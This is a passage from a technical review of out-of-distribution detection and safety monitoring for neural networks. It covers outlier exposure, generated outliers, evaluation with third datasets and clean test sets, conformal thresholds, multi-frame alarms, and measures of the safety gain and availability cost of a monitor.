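They also suggest letting a detector learn from unlabelled inputs in service, for instance to estimate the share of outliers. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (July 2026) shows that this has limits, again by comparing two worlds. Suppose a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar inputs suddenly rejects 14.5% of inputs in service. This could mean that 10% of the inputs are now outliers, all with scores beyond the threshold, or that there are no outliers and the familiar inputs have drifted. If the scores have the same distribution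 in both worlds, no analysis of them can determine which explanation is right.

In the second world, a detector that guarantees at most 5% false alarms may reject no more than 5% of the inputs. It must then do the same in the first world, where it catches at most $5/14.5$, or 34%, of the outliers, although the original threshold would have caught them all. In general, for a permitted false-alarm rate $a$ and a share of outliers $\pi$, the detector can be sure of keeping at most

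$$\kappa = \frac{a}{\pi + a(1-\pi)}$$

of the detections that the correct threshold would make. With 1% outliers instead of 10%, the ceiling is 84%. It applies to the worst case, and a detector may do better when the outliers are easier to tell apart. In the paper's experiments, the proposed method kept a median of 81%, 75% and 54% of the detections as the share of outliers rose. The limit concerns methods that use no labels, so an operator can get past it by having people examine some of the rejected inputs.

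## Training and testing with substitute outliers

Familiar data alone rarely determine what a detector should reject, so developers supply examples that stand in for unknown inputs. These auxiliary outliers can be photographs from another collection, sentences from another source or generated images. Some developers train networks on them, and almost all test detectors with them. In both cases, the result depends on how closely the substitutes resemble the inputs the detector later receives in use.

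### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, adds auxiliary outliers to a classifier's training and penalises confident answers to them. For a network with $K$ classes, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

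The first term is the usual classification loss, which is small when the network gives the correct class $y$ a high probability. The second term is averaged over the auxiliary outliers $x'$ and is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, $1/K$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1 for text, which hardly changed the classifier's accuracy.

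Suppose the retinal model gives a chest X-ray probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The penalty for this answer is 2.40, compared with 1.10 for an answer of one third each, so training on the X-ray moves the probabilities closer together. After training, the maximum softmax probability is still the OOD score, and the detector needs no extra computation in service.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) proposed the same penalty in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*. They preferred it to an extra "unknown" class, which would require the network to move the features of all unknown inputs into one region, even if those inputs have little in common. The penalty allows an unknown input to share features with a known class as long as those features are weak. A second version therefore also shrinks the features of auxiliary outliers toward zero and keeps those of familiar inputs above a minimum length.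 If the last layer has no constant terms, features of zero give logits of zero and thus equal probabilities.

Li and colleagues later showed that an extra class can miss outliers that don't resemble its training examples. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown, since they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

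Outlier exposure worked much more broadly in the 2018 experiments. The table gives average results for the softmax score before and after the extra training.

| Classifier's training data | Auxiliary outliers | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.731 | 0.879 |
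| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | ImageNet-22K | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Film reviews | Wikipedia sentences | 0.616 | 0.893 |

80 Million Tiny Images is a collection of small pictures from the web. ImageNet-22K covers about 22,000 classes, and the team removed the standard 1,000 classes from it. After the training, a threshold that caught 95% of outliers still raised false alarms on 9.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 38.5% of CIFAR-100 images.

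### Which auxiliary sets helped

Realistic and varied outliers helped most. When Hendrycks and colleagues used familiar images with added noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and did not get better at detecting other outliers. Real photographs raised the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 0.881 to 0.972, whereas images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real, raised it only to 0.896.

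The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-100 classifier gained almost nothing from CIFAR-10 images used as outliers, which show only ten kinds of object. A CIFAR-10 classifier improved when the number of CIFAR-100 classes among its outliers rose from 10 to 30, but hardly at all after that. As few as 50,000 of the 80 million web pictures gave nearly the full benefit.

The auxiliary outliers did not have to look like the test outliers. The house-number classifier, trained with ordinary photographs as outliers, also detected emojis and letters from street signs. But if the auxiliary outliers differ obviously from the training data, the network can learn to spot only that difference. In the text experiments, detection improved considerably after the team edited the outlier sentences to look more like the training data. Concentrating on the hardest outliers, however,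 made the network slightly worse at recognising noise.

The method also improved density models. Training a CIFAR-10 PixelCNN++ model to assign lower density to auxiliary outliers raised its AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.158 to 0.758.

These gains are partly due to the breadth of the auxiliary sets. The team removed the CIFAR images from the 80 million web pictures, but many of the remaining pictures probably show the same kinds of object and scene as the test sets. The network had therefore often seen similar things in training, even though the test images themselves were new, so results on emojis are better evidence of transfer than results on scenery.

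### The distance between substitutes and real outliers

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, express this dependence as a bound. Under certain assumptions, a network trained with outlier exposure satisfies, with high probability,

$$R_{\text{in}} + \alpha R_{\text{out}} \;\le\; \min_{w}\big(R_{\text{in}} + \alpha R_{\text{aux}}\big) + \alpha L\,W(D_{\text{out}}, D_{\text{aux}}) + O\!\big(1/\sqrt{n}\big) + O\!\big(1/\sqrt{m}\big)$$

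The left side is the trained network's expected loss on familiar inputs plus $\alpha$ times its loss on the real outliers. The minimum on the right is the lowest loss that any weights $w$ could achieve on familiar inputs and auxiliary outliers. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the real and the auxiliary outliers, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change as an input changes. The last two terms shrink as the numbers of familiar examples, $n$, and auxiliary outliers, $m$, grow.

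Collecting more outliers of the same sort therefore reduces only the last term, not the distance $W$, which nobody can measure without the real outliers. But the bound is only an upper limit, so a network may still catch outliers far from its auxiliary set, as the emojis show.

Wang and colleagues reduce the effect of the distance between auxiliary and real outliers by training on altered outliers. For each auxiliary outlier, their algorithm searches for a small change to its features that makes the network's answer as wrong as possible, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. They then train the network to give uncertain answers for the altered version too. On the CIFAR benchmarks, this lowered the average FPR95 by between 2.0 and 13.5 percentage points compared with ordinary outlier exposure. The developer still has to choose how far the search may go, because a short range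 may not reach the real outliers and a long one may produce features that look familiar.

### The cost under covariate shift

In 2025, Li and colleagues tested what else outlier exposure does to a classifier. They trained some ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and others with auxiliary outliers from TIN-597, a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six test sets with new classes, but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, probably because digits look so different from photographs.

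They then tested the networks on images of the ten known classes under covariate shift, such as pictures from other collections and CIFAR-10 images with fog, blur or noise. The networks trained with outlier exposure were over 10% less accurate on these images than the ordinary networks, and were also less accurate on ordinary test images. Accuracy depends only on which class a network ranks highest, so outlier exposure must have changed some of those rankings as well as lowering confidence.

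The training recipe may account for part of the difference from 2018. Hendrycks and colleagues trained finished classifiers for ten more passes through the data. Li and colleagues used outliers from the start, for 100 passes, with two outliers for every familiar image. Their result shows that a developer needs to measure the loss in performance, although the loss may be smaller with other versions of the method. If a runway detector can still find the runway in light fog, training that makes it worse in fog could do more harm than the extra detections prevent.

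### Generated outliers

Real outliers are sometimes hard to collect, so other methods generate them. Isaac-Medina and Breckon (2025) describe several in *Dream-Box*. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS) generates features instead of images. It fits a normal distribution to the features of each known class and samples points from its low-probability edge. For example, if one feature of a class has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 could serve as an outlier. Feature Flow Synthesis (FFS) uses a reversible function to turn the features of all classes into a simpler distribution, then generates the outliers there.

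Both methods place outliers close to the known classes, where a detector most needs them, but they can vary only features that the network already computes. For example, points around the edge of a cat cluster would do little to help a network distinguish dogs from cats if it computes much the same features for both. Developers also can't tell what a list of feature values represents by looking at it.

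Image generators avoid the second problem. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes Dream-OOD, which learns a feature space linked to the names of the known classes and picks low-likelihood points from it. A diffusion model then turns these points into realistic pictures.

Isaac-Medina and Breckon extended this idea to object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object and name it. Their method, Dream-Box, erases the object inside a box in a training photograph and uses a diffusion model to paint an outlier there. One version uses 20 written prompts for impossible objects, such as a transparent dog that looks both solid and liquid. The other adds random noise to the numerical representation of the class name. Too little noise produces an ordinary object, such as a bus, and too much produces something that no longer looks like an object.

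They trained detectors on 20 classes of everyday objects and tested them on 930 photographs without any of those classes.

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers in training | 56.9% | 0.837 |
| VOS | 47.8% | 0.890 |
| FFS | 44.2% | 0.897 |
| Dream-Box, written prompts | 59.4% | 0.804 |
| Dream-Box, noise added to class names | 65.0% | 0.793 |

The generated features improved detection, but the generated pictures did slightly worse than the energy score alone. The noise version's result also comes from the best of five noise levels, and Isaac-Medina and Breckon acknowledge that choosing the level in advance would require knowing how far away the real outliers are. This experiment gives no reason to expect that better-looking outliers make a better detector. The pictures are still useful because a developer can see when a "strange" bus is just a bus and remove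 it.

### Testing with a third dataset

A test can overstate a detector's ability if it uses the same kind of outlier that the developer used to build the detector. In the retinal example, suppose the developer sets the threshold using familiar photographs, the lowest of which scored 0.60, and chest X-rays, which scored 0.55. A threshold of 0.575 separates the two groups perfectly. If the test also consists of retinal photographs and chest X-rays, the detector may score close to 100%. But it will accept the photograph of an unlisted disease, which scored 0.93, and the cross-sectional scan, which scored 0.70.

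Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets, called OD-test, to expose this problem. It has four steps:

1. Fit the detector's main parts on the source set, the familiar data. For a softmax detector, this means training the classifier.
2. Choose the threshold and any other settings that best separate held-out source images from a first set of outliers.
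3. Measure accuracy on new source images and a second set of outliers, without changing anything. Familiar and unfamiliar images count equally, so guessing gives 50%.
4. Repeat this with every suitable combination of datasets and average the results.

In the retinal example, the X-rays would be the first set of outliers and the unlisted disease might be the second. The detector accepts every image in such a test, so its accuracy is 50%.

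Shafaei and colleagues used seven image collections and two kinds of random noise to compare ordinary tests on 46 pairs of datasets with OD-test on 308 triplets. The difference was clearest for a network trained directly to tell the source images from the first outliers, which was almost perfect on pairs but averaged 68% accuracy on triplets. Such a network can succeed on a pair by learning any difference between the two collections, perhaps in sharpness or typical colours, but that difference may not separate the source images from a third collection.

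Two-dataset tests generally overstated the accuracy of detectors with more adjustable parameters the most. A threshold on the softmax probability has only one number to adjust, whereas a network has millions. ODIN did best on larger images, but its average accuracy was below 80%. Simple methods, such as comparing pixels with the nearest training images, did well on small grey pictures, but pixel comparison was close to guessing on larger and more varied photographs.

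Most benchmarks now report AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold, so they avoid one source of inflated results. Developers can still choose a score, a network layer or a setting such as ODIN's $\varepsilon$ based on results on the test outliers, so a third dataset remains useful for checking those choices.

### Test outliers that show known classes

Even a well-designed test gives wrong results if some of the "outliers" belong to classes the model was trained on. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the common outlier test sets for ImageNet classifiers and counted how many showed one of ImageNet's thousand classes.

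| Test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB, easy part | 53.4% |
| SSB, hard part | 41.6% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from the labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other images happen to contain a known object, such as a plate next to a table knife.

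A perfect detector would score badly on such a set. If it accepts 95% of familiar images, it should also accept about 95% of the Places images that show known objects. Those images make up 59.5% of Places, so the detector's FPR95 would be 56.5%. Its AUROC would be about 0.70, because it would rank those images against other familiar images no better than chance.

The errors can also favour the worse detector. In one picture of an empty desert road, a vision transformer confidently recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, but this was scored as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and had low confidence, which was scored as a correct rejection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images showing ImageNet classes from Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for the softmax score and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance.

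Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that the "striped" texture class often shows zebras, which have their own class in ImageNet. Some of the confident answers on striped textures may therefore have been right, which weakens one of Li and colleagues' examples against logit scores.

Newer test sets have largely fixed this fault by having people check the images. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and looked at every image themselves. ImageNet-OOD is larger, with 31,807 images from 637 classes, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as clean and manually curated. Fi-ImageNet-1k also removes differences in how the images were collected.

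Separate results for each NINCO class show failures that an average would hide. The best detector in the 2023 comparison, a vision transformer using the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, usually as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it tended to confuse with bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for each class along with the average.

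They added 17 sets of simple artificial images, which they call unit tests. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images in that set. The Mahalanobis distance on a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, accepted every completely black image, while the softmax score on the same network rejected them all. A covered lens or a broken camera could produce such an image, and testing only on images of animals and food would not reveal the problem.

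Checking images by hand doesn't make the classes representative. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose classes that were difficult and varied, and they note that nobody can draw a random sample of the concepts that might appear in use.

### Rankings that change with the outliers

Even when test sets are clean, the best detector can vary from one to another. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared the maximum softmax probability, ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance and a distance method of their own on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. They used the same network design throughout and no outliers for tuning. No method beat any other on all 16 pairs. The Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 pairs, but on only 3 when they used a tenth of the training images.

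The small training set is a particular problem for the Mahalanobis distance, which requires estimating how every pair of features varies together. With 512 features, that means estimating about 131,000 values from a few thousand images.

Two artificial examples in the paper show that the results also depend on the outliers. Each has two known classes in a plane, separated by a line. In the first example, the outliers lie far from both classes and far from the line. The classifier assigns them higher confidence than the familiar points, so the softmax score has an AUROC of 0, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the second, the outliers lie close to the line, near a few stray familiar points. The classifier assigns these outliers low confidence, so the softmax score has an AUROC of 1, but the distance score has an AUROC of only 0.325 because the outliers are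 so close to the stray points.

Both classifiers label all the familiar test points correctly, so accuracy doesn't help in choosing which score to use. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that the general problem is too broad and that researchers should study more specific ones. The comparisons from 2026 support this, since the best detector still varies by test set. A developer of a runway detector learns more from results on fog, glare and blocked lenses than from an average over plants, textures and house numbers.

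### Searching for the outliers a detector misses

A fixed test set covers only some variations of each kind of outlier. It may include many house numbers but few that are tilted, tinted pink or partly out of view. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) search for the variations that a detector is most likely to accept.

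The first step is to define a space of possible variations. One space uses five numbers to rotate, shift, stretch or slant an image. Another uses four to change its brightness, contrast and colours. A third uses a GAN trained on the test outliers, which turns a list of 64 numbers into a new image of a house number or face.

The search then moves through this space in small random steps. The detector gives every image a score $f$, which is high when the image is unfamiliar. If a step lowers the score, the search always takes it. If a step raises the score by $\Delta$, the search takes it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, which is 37% when $\Delta$ and $T$ are both 1. Occasionally accepting a higher score lets the search leave a point where every small change raises the score. After 2,000 steps, the search keeps the lowest-scoring image it found.

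The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10 detectors with images of house numbers as outliers. ATOM is a form of outlier exposure that concentrates on informative outliers and also trains on deliberately manipulated images. CSI learns features without labels by comparing altered versions of images.

| Detector | Ordinary test | Rotated or stretched | Recoloured | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
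| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |

The four detectors look equally good on the ordinary test, but the search reveals large differences and specific weaknesses. The Mahalanobis detector, for instance, accepted images with a lot of pink or cyan. CSI performed best here, probably because its training included similar rotations and colour changes, but its AUROC on generated faces was only 0.484. Training against tiny changes to individual pixels gave little protection against larger ones. One detector with a mathematical guarantee for tiny changes fell from 0.943 to 0.565 when the search could rotate and stretch the images.

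These are worst cases, because each image in the searched test is the most misleading of about 2,000 attempts. An AUROC of 0.620 doesn't mean that outlier exposure would do this badly on a random sample of house numbers. For weather and camera faults, the ordinary result may predict performance better, and the search is mainly useful for finding weaknesses to fix. The lower AUROC is more relevant in cyber-security, where an attacker who can see a detector's scores could run the same kind of search.

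Outlier images that one detector missed were often missed by others of a similar design. But outlier exposure and CSI work differently, and each detected the other's worst cases. Using both could therefore catch some outliers that one alone would miss, but it would also raise more false alarms.

### What a test can establish

A test with substitute outliers can measure how often a detector misses outliers of a particular kind. For the retinal model, these kinds might be photographs of unlisted diseases, images from other types of scanner, badly blurred photographs and pictures of something other than an eye. By the 3/n rule, a detector that catches all 50 outliers of one kind could still have a true miss rate of about 6% for that kind.

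To test whether a detector can catch unexpected kinds of outlier, the developer can leave one kind out of training and tuning at a time. They might train and tune with scanner changes, blur and pictures of other objects, then test on unlisted diseases. Repeating this for each kind gives four results, and the worst is often more informative than the average. Holding back a few images from every kind would not test the same thing, because the detector would already have learned from each kind.

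The evidence is weaker if the network's web-scale training data already included the held-back kind of outlier. Repeated testing also weakens it, because a developer who keeps adjusting the detector until it passes has in effect tuned it on that kind. Hodge and colleagues call for independent testers to verify a model before deployment. Those testers could keep some kinds of outlier secret from the developers.

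Good results on every held-back kind of outlier are limited evidence about kinds that nobody has named. Suppose a detector does well on ten held-back kinds. If these were a random sample of all the kinds that could occur, the detector might still fail on up to 26% of kinds, at 95% confidence. Because someone had to think of the ten kinds, they are not a random sample, and even this bound may not hold. Adding thousands of images of the same ten kinds would make the result for each kind more precise but would not lower the bound.

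## Thresholds, false alarms and what happens after an alarm

To act on an OOD score, a system needs a threshold for raising an alarm and a plan for what to do after one. Tests with substitute outliers help a developer choose a score, but the developer must also decide how many acceptable inputs the system can reject and still be useful.

### Setting the false-alarm rate

Conformal calibration lets the developer choose the false-alarm rate in advance. The developer sets aside $n$ familiar inputs that played no part in training and records their scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, where a high score means the input is unusual. A new input with score $s$ gets the p-value

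$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

where # stands for the number of calibration scores at least as high as $s$. If there are 999 calibration inputs and 4 of them are more unusual than the new one, the p-value is 5/1000, or 0.005. A detector that raises an alarm whenever $p$ is at most 0.01 would reject this input.

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning the calibration inputs and the new input are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. Under this assumption, the new input is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of being one of the ten most unusual. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 1%, whatever score the detector uses.

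The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) leaves it out and divides by $n$. An input more unusual than every calibration input then gets a p-value of zero, which no finite sample can justify. With the 1 included, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a detector needs at least 99 calibration inputs for a false-alarm rate of 1% and 999,999 for one in a million.

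The 1% is an average over possible calibration sets. For any one set of 999 inputs, the long-run false-alarm rate usually lies between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The 1% is also an average over inputs. If 1% of retinal photographs come from an old camera, a detector could reject all of those and nothing else. It would meet the 1% limit, but a clinic that owns the old camera would get an alarm for every patient.

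Conformal calibration limits false alarms on familiar inputs but does not guarantee that a detector will catch outliers. If the limit is set at 1%, a detector that used a random number as its score would meet it but catch only 1% of outliers. The limit on false alarms can also fail if familiar inputs change after calibration, for example because a hospital replaces its scanner.

A developer who has some outliers can use them to choose the threshold. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps against threats other than those the outliers represent. They built 24 monitors from three image datasets, two networks and four scores. Each monitor had to reject its network's wrong answers and faced nine threats, including new classes, blur and deliberately manipulated images.

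Thresholds worked best when the team tuned them on familiar images plus samples of the threat the monitor would face. Without those samples, tuning on familiar images alone worked better, with the network's mistakes on them serving as examples of what to reject. Adding the eight other threats did not help. In one case the team examined closely, the mixture spread out the scores of both right and wrong answers, so the threshold that suited the mixture was wrong for the actual threat. A broad set of outliers can therefore improve a network's training, as outlier exposure did, but still be a poor basis for a threshold.

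The threshold also depends on which measure the developer maximises. Dang and colleagues first maximised F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In 116 of 864 runs, this produced a threshold that rejected every test image. They got more balanced results by maximising the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers accepted. This mean is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

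### Combining evidence over successive frames

A camera that delivers 20 frames per second produces a false alarm about every five seconds if the detector rejects 1% of familiar frames. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combine the p-values of several frames. For a chosen $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, they compute

$$M = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon\, p_i^{\,\epsilon-1}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a frame with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies $M$ by 5, and a frame with a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Five frames at 0.01 bring $M$ to 3,125, while five at 0.5 bring it to 0.18. (Cai and Koutsoukos average $M$ over all values of $\epsilon$, so they don't have to pick one.) If the frames are familiar and their p-values are independent, each factor averages 1, and $M$ has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

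However, successive video frames are not independent. In one simulated drive, the detector's autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly, which kept the p-values low until the car had passed the sign. One of the detectors therefore multiplies only the p-values in a short sliding window and uses an alarm threshold chosen by experiment. The 1% guarantee does not apply to such a detector, and the evidence that it works comes from tests.

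In the main test, a simulated car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h had to brake for a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. A network trained only on scenes with light rain estimated the distance from camera images. In 92 of 200 runs, the rain became heavier than in any training image. In one of these runs, the distance estimate was off by almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

In every setting that Cai and Koutsoukos report, the detectors raised at most two false alarms in the 108 familiar runs and missed none of the 92 others. By the 3/n rule, the true miss rate could still be about 3%. On average, the alarm came 12 to 21 frames (0.6 to 1.0 seconds) after the rain exceeded the training range. At 100 km/h, the car covers 17 to 29 metres in that time. Part of the delay arose because the rain grew heavier gradually, so the first images outside the range looked much like those inside it.

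With a window of five frames, a higher threshold cut the false alarms from two to one but lengthened the average delay from 15 to 21 frames. A window of 20 frames produced no false alarms with a delay of 13 frames, so a longer window does not always mean a later alarm. Combining frames works well for conditions that last, such as rain or a dirty lens, but is less useful for an object that appears suddenly and requires a reaction within a few frames.

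### When bad inputs are rare

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 10 are bad, and its detector catches 99% of bad inputs and raises false alarms on 1% of acceptable ones. On average, the detector catches 9.9 bad inputs and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is correct.

This detector would have an excellent benchmark score, an AUROC of at least 0.98, because AUROC does not depend on how rare the bad inputs are. When one group is much larger than the other, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve instead (*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 0.1%, and recall is the share of bad inputs caught, here 99%.

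Catching all 10 bad inputs instead of 9.9 would hardly change the precision. To make half the alarms correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 100,000. A second check can help if its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. If it had the same error rates, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 and keep 9.8 of the 9.9 true ones. A second detector that used the same features as the first would help much less.

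A p-value of 0.005 means that at most 0.5% of familiar inputs would look this unusual. It does not mean that the input has a 99.5% chance of being out-of-distribution, because if outliers are rare enough, most inputs with such a p-value are still familiar.

Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on the response to each one. A computer can easily take a second picture 10,000 times, but security analysts may not have time to investigate that many alerts. Bad inputs also tend to arrive together. Fog may be rare over a year of landings, but on a foggy morning it affects nearly every frame, so an alarm is more likely to be correct when there is fog in the weather report.

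### Judging a monitor by the errors it stops

In another test by Cai and Koutsoukos, lines painted on a simulated road misled a self-driving car. Their detector raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. In the other 36 runs, the alarm was correct as an OOD detection but was not needed to prevent a crash.

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a monitor by the model errors it stops. A network can be right on OOD inputs and wrong on familiar ones, so even a good OOD detector rejects some correct answers and accepts some errors. They add that researchers need not test for unfamiliarity as a substitute for error, because they can already tell from labelled test data which answers are wrong. They call the task of finding wrong answers out-of-model-scope detection.

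The experiment used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers as familiar data. Each was paired with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with changes in brightness, sharpness or resolution, and three with manipulated images. Testing each pair on two networks gave 54 combinations. The simulated flawless OOD detector described earlier also rejected many correct answers on altered images.

With new classes, that detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, but this figure depends heavily on how many outliers the test contains. Suppose a network is 93% accurate on 10,000 familiar images and the test adds 10,000 images of new classes. The network misclassifies 700 familiar images and all 10,000 new ones, so a flawless OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,700 errors, or 93%. If the test adds only 100 images of new classes, the detector catches 100 of 800 errors, or 12.5%. When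 outliers are rare, most errors may therefore occur on familiar inputs, so the argument is stronger for real systems than it appears from the published figure.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking changed with the task. The monitor Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input only if its features lie inside boxes drawn around the training features, caught the largest share of the network's errors but did not stand out at detecting OOD inputs. When the team drew the boxes around only the correctly classified training images, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of alarms that were correct stayed at 68%.

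A system can also remain safe when one of its components makes an error. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these changes made the cart's movements very unlike those in training, but the pole stayed up.

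Lin and colleagues therefore predict danger directly. Their monitor forecasts the vehicle's next five positions and its distance to obstacles, then subtracts a margin for error. If a forecast is too optimistic by more than the margin, the method moves toward a larger margin, and otherwise toward a smaller one. This method, called adaptive conformal prediction, does not require exchangeability. Over a long period, the share of forecasts that are too optimistic by more than the margin approaches a chosen target, such as 10%.

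The guarantee is weak over short periods. With the settings in the paper, the share of failures could reach about 20% over 200 steps, and they could all occur in the most dangerous stretch. The method also assumes that the system knows exactly where the obstacles are. A car that relies on a camera gets that information from the network whose errors are the original concern.

### Why unfamiliarity still matters

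Developers can count errors only on inputs they already have and whose correct answers they know. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, acknowledge that their tests assume data representative of the operational design domain, an assumption that would need strong justification in practice. A monitor that stops every error caused by blur and glare may still miss errors caused by a fault that nobody has tested. Developers can measure distance from the training data for any input, even one that nobody foresaw, and networks usually become less accurate as that distance grows.

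An experiment in the same paper supports this reply. The team monitored a CIFAR-10 classifier with 79% accuracy, using either the classifier's own features or those of a separately trained autoencoder. They set both monitors to reject 30% of the training images and tested them on images with altered brightness. The autoencoder monitor caught 57% of the classifier's errors, while the monitor using the classifier's own features caught 23%. However, the autoencoder monitor also wrongly rejected 30% of all the images, compared with 15% for the other monitor. Dario and colleagues found a similar pattern on corrupted runway images. A monitor of image properties caught errors that a monitor of the network's internal values missed, but it often did so by rejecting every image.

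Guérin and colleagues are right that error counts are the better measure wherever labelled data exist. But if two monitors stop the same errors in every available test, and only one also flags inputs far from anything tested, error counts don't reflect the difference. For a system that may meet unforeseen inputs, this difference is a good reason to choose the monitor that flags them.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

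Guerin and colleagues propose three measures that show the benefit and the cost of a monitor together. In the simplest version, every wrong answer is equally dangerous and every right answer equally useful. For $n$ inputs,

$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{\text{wrong answers rejected}}{n}, \qquad \text{residual hazard} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{n}$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \frac{\text{right answers rejected}}{n}$$

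The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard without a monitor. Suppose a network receives 100 inputs and gets 20 of them wrong:

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Lenient | 12 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Strict | 17 | 28 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
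| Rejects everything | 20 | 80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |

The strict monitor blocks five more errors than the lenient one, but it also blocks 22 more correct answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would cause and what the system does when it has no answer.

Errors also differ in severity. Mistaking a 30 km/h speed limit sign for a 20 km/h one is less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The general version of the measures therefore scores what happens to the whole system after each answer, which can completely change how a monitor is rated.

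Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that had to brake for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. They ran 53 simulations with faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise in the camera images. When they counted detection errors, the monitor looked good, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. When they counted accidents, it prevented only half of them, and the availability cost rose to 0.800. Every alarm stopped the car and ended the run, so a single false alarm eliminated all the remaining driving time.

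In another experiment, a drone had to find an emergency landing site. Its monitor rejected about 80% of the unsafe candidates, but the hazard of the chosen site fell by only about a third. For some images the monitor reduced safety, because it rejected a good site and left no other. The drone then had to stop its motors and open a parachute wherever it was.

### Choosing a response

An alarm makes a system safer only if the response is less dangerous than acting on the network's answer.

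| Response | Suitable when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | the task can wait or another source can provide the answer | the system needs an answer continuously |
| Ask a person | the person has enough time and information | the situation requires a reaction within seconds |
| Switch to a simpler controller | the controller can work without the suspect network | it depends on the same faulty data |
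| Stop | standing still is safe | other traffic is close behind, or the vehicle is in the air |

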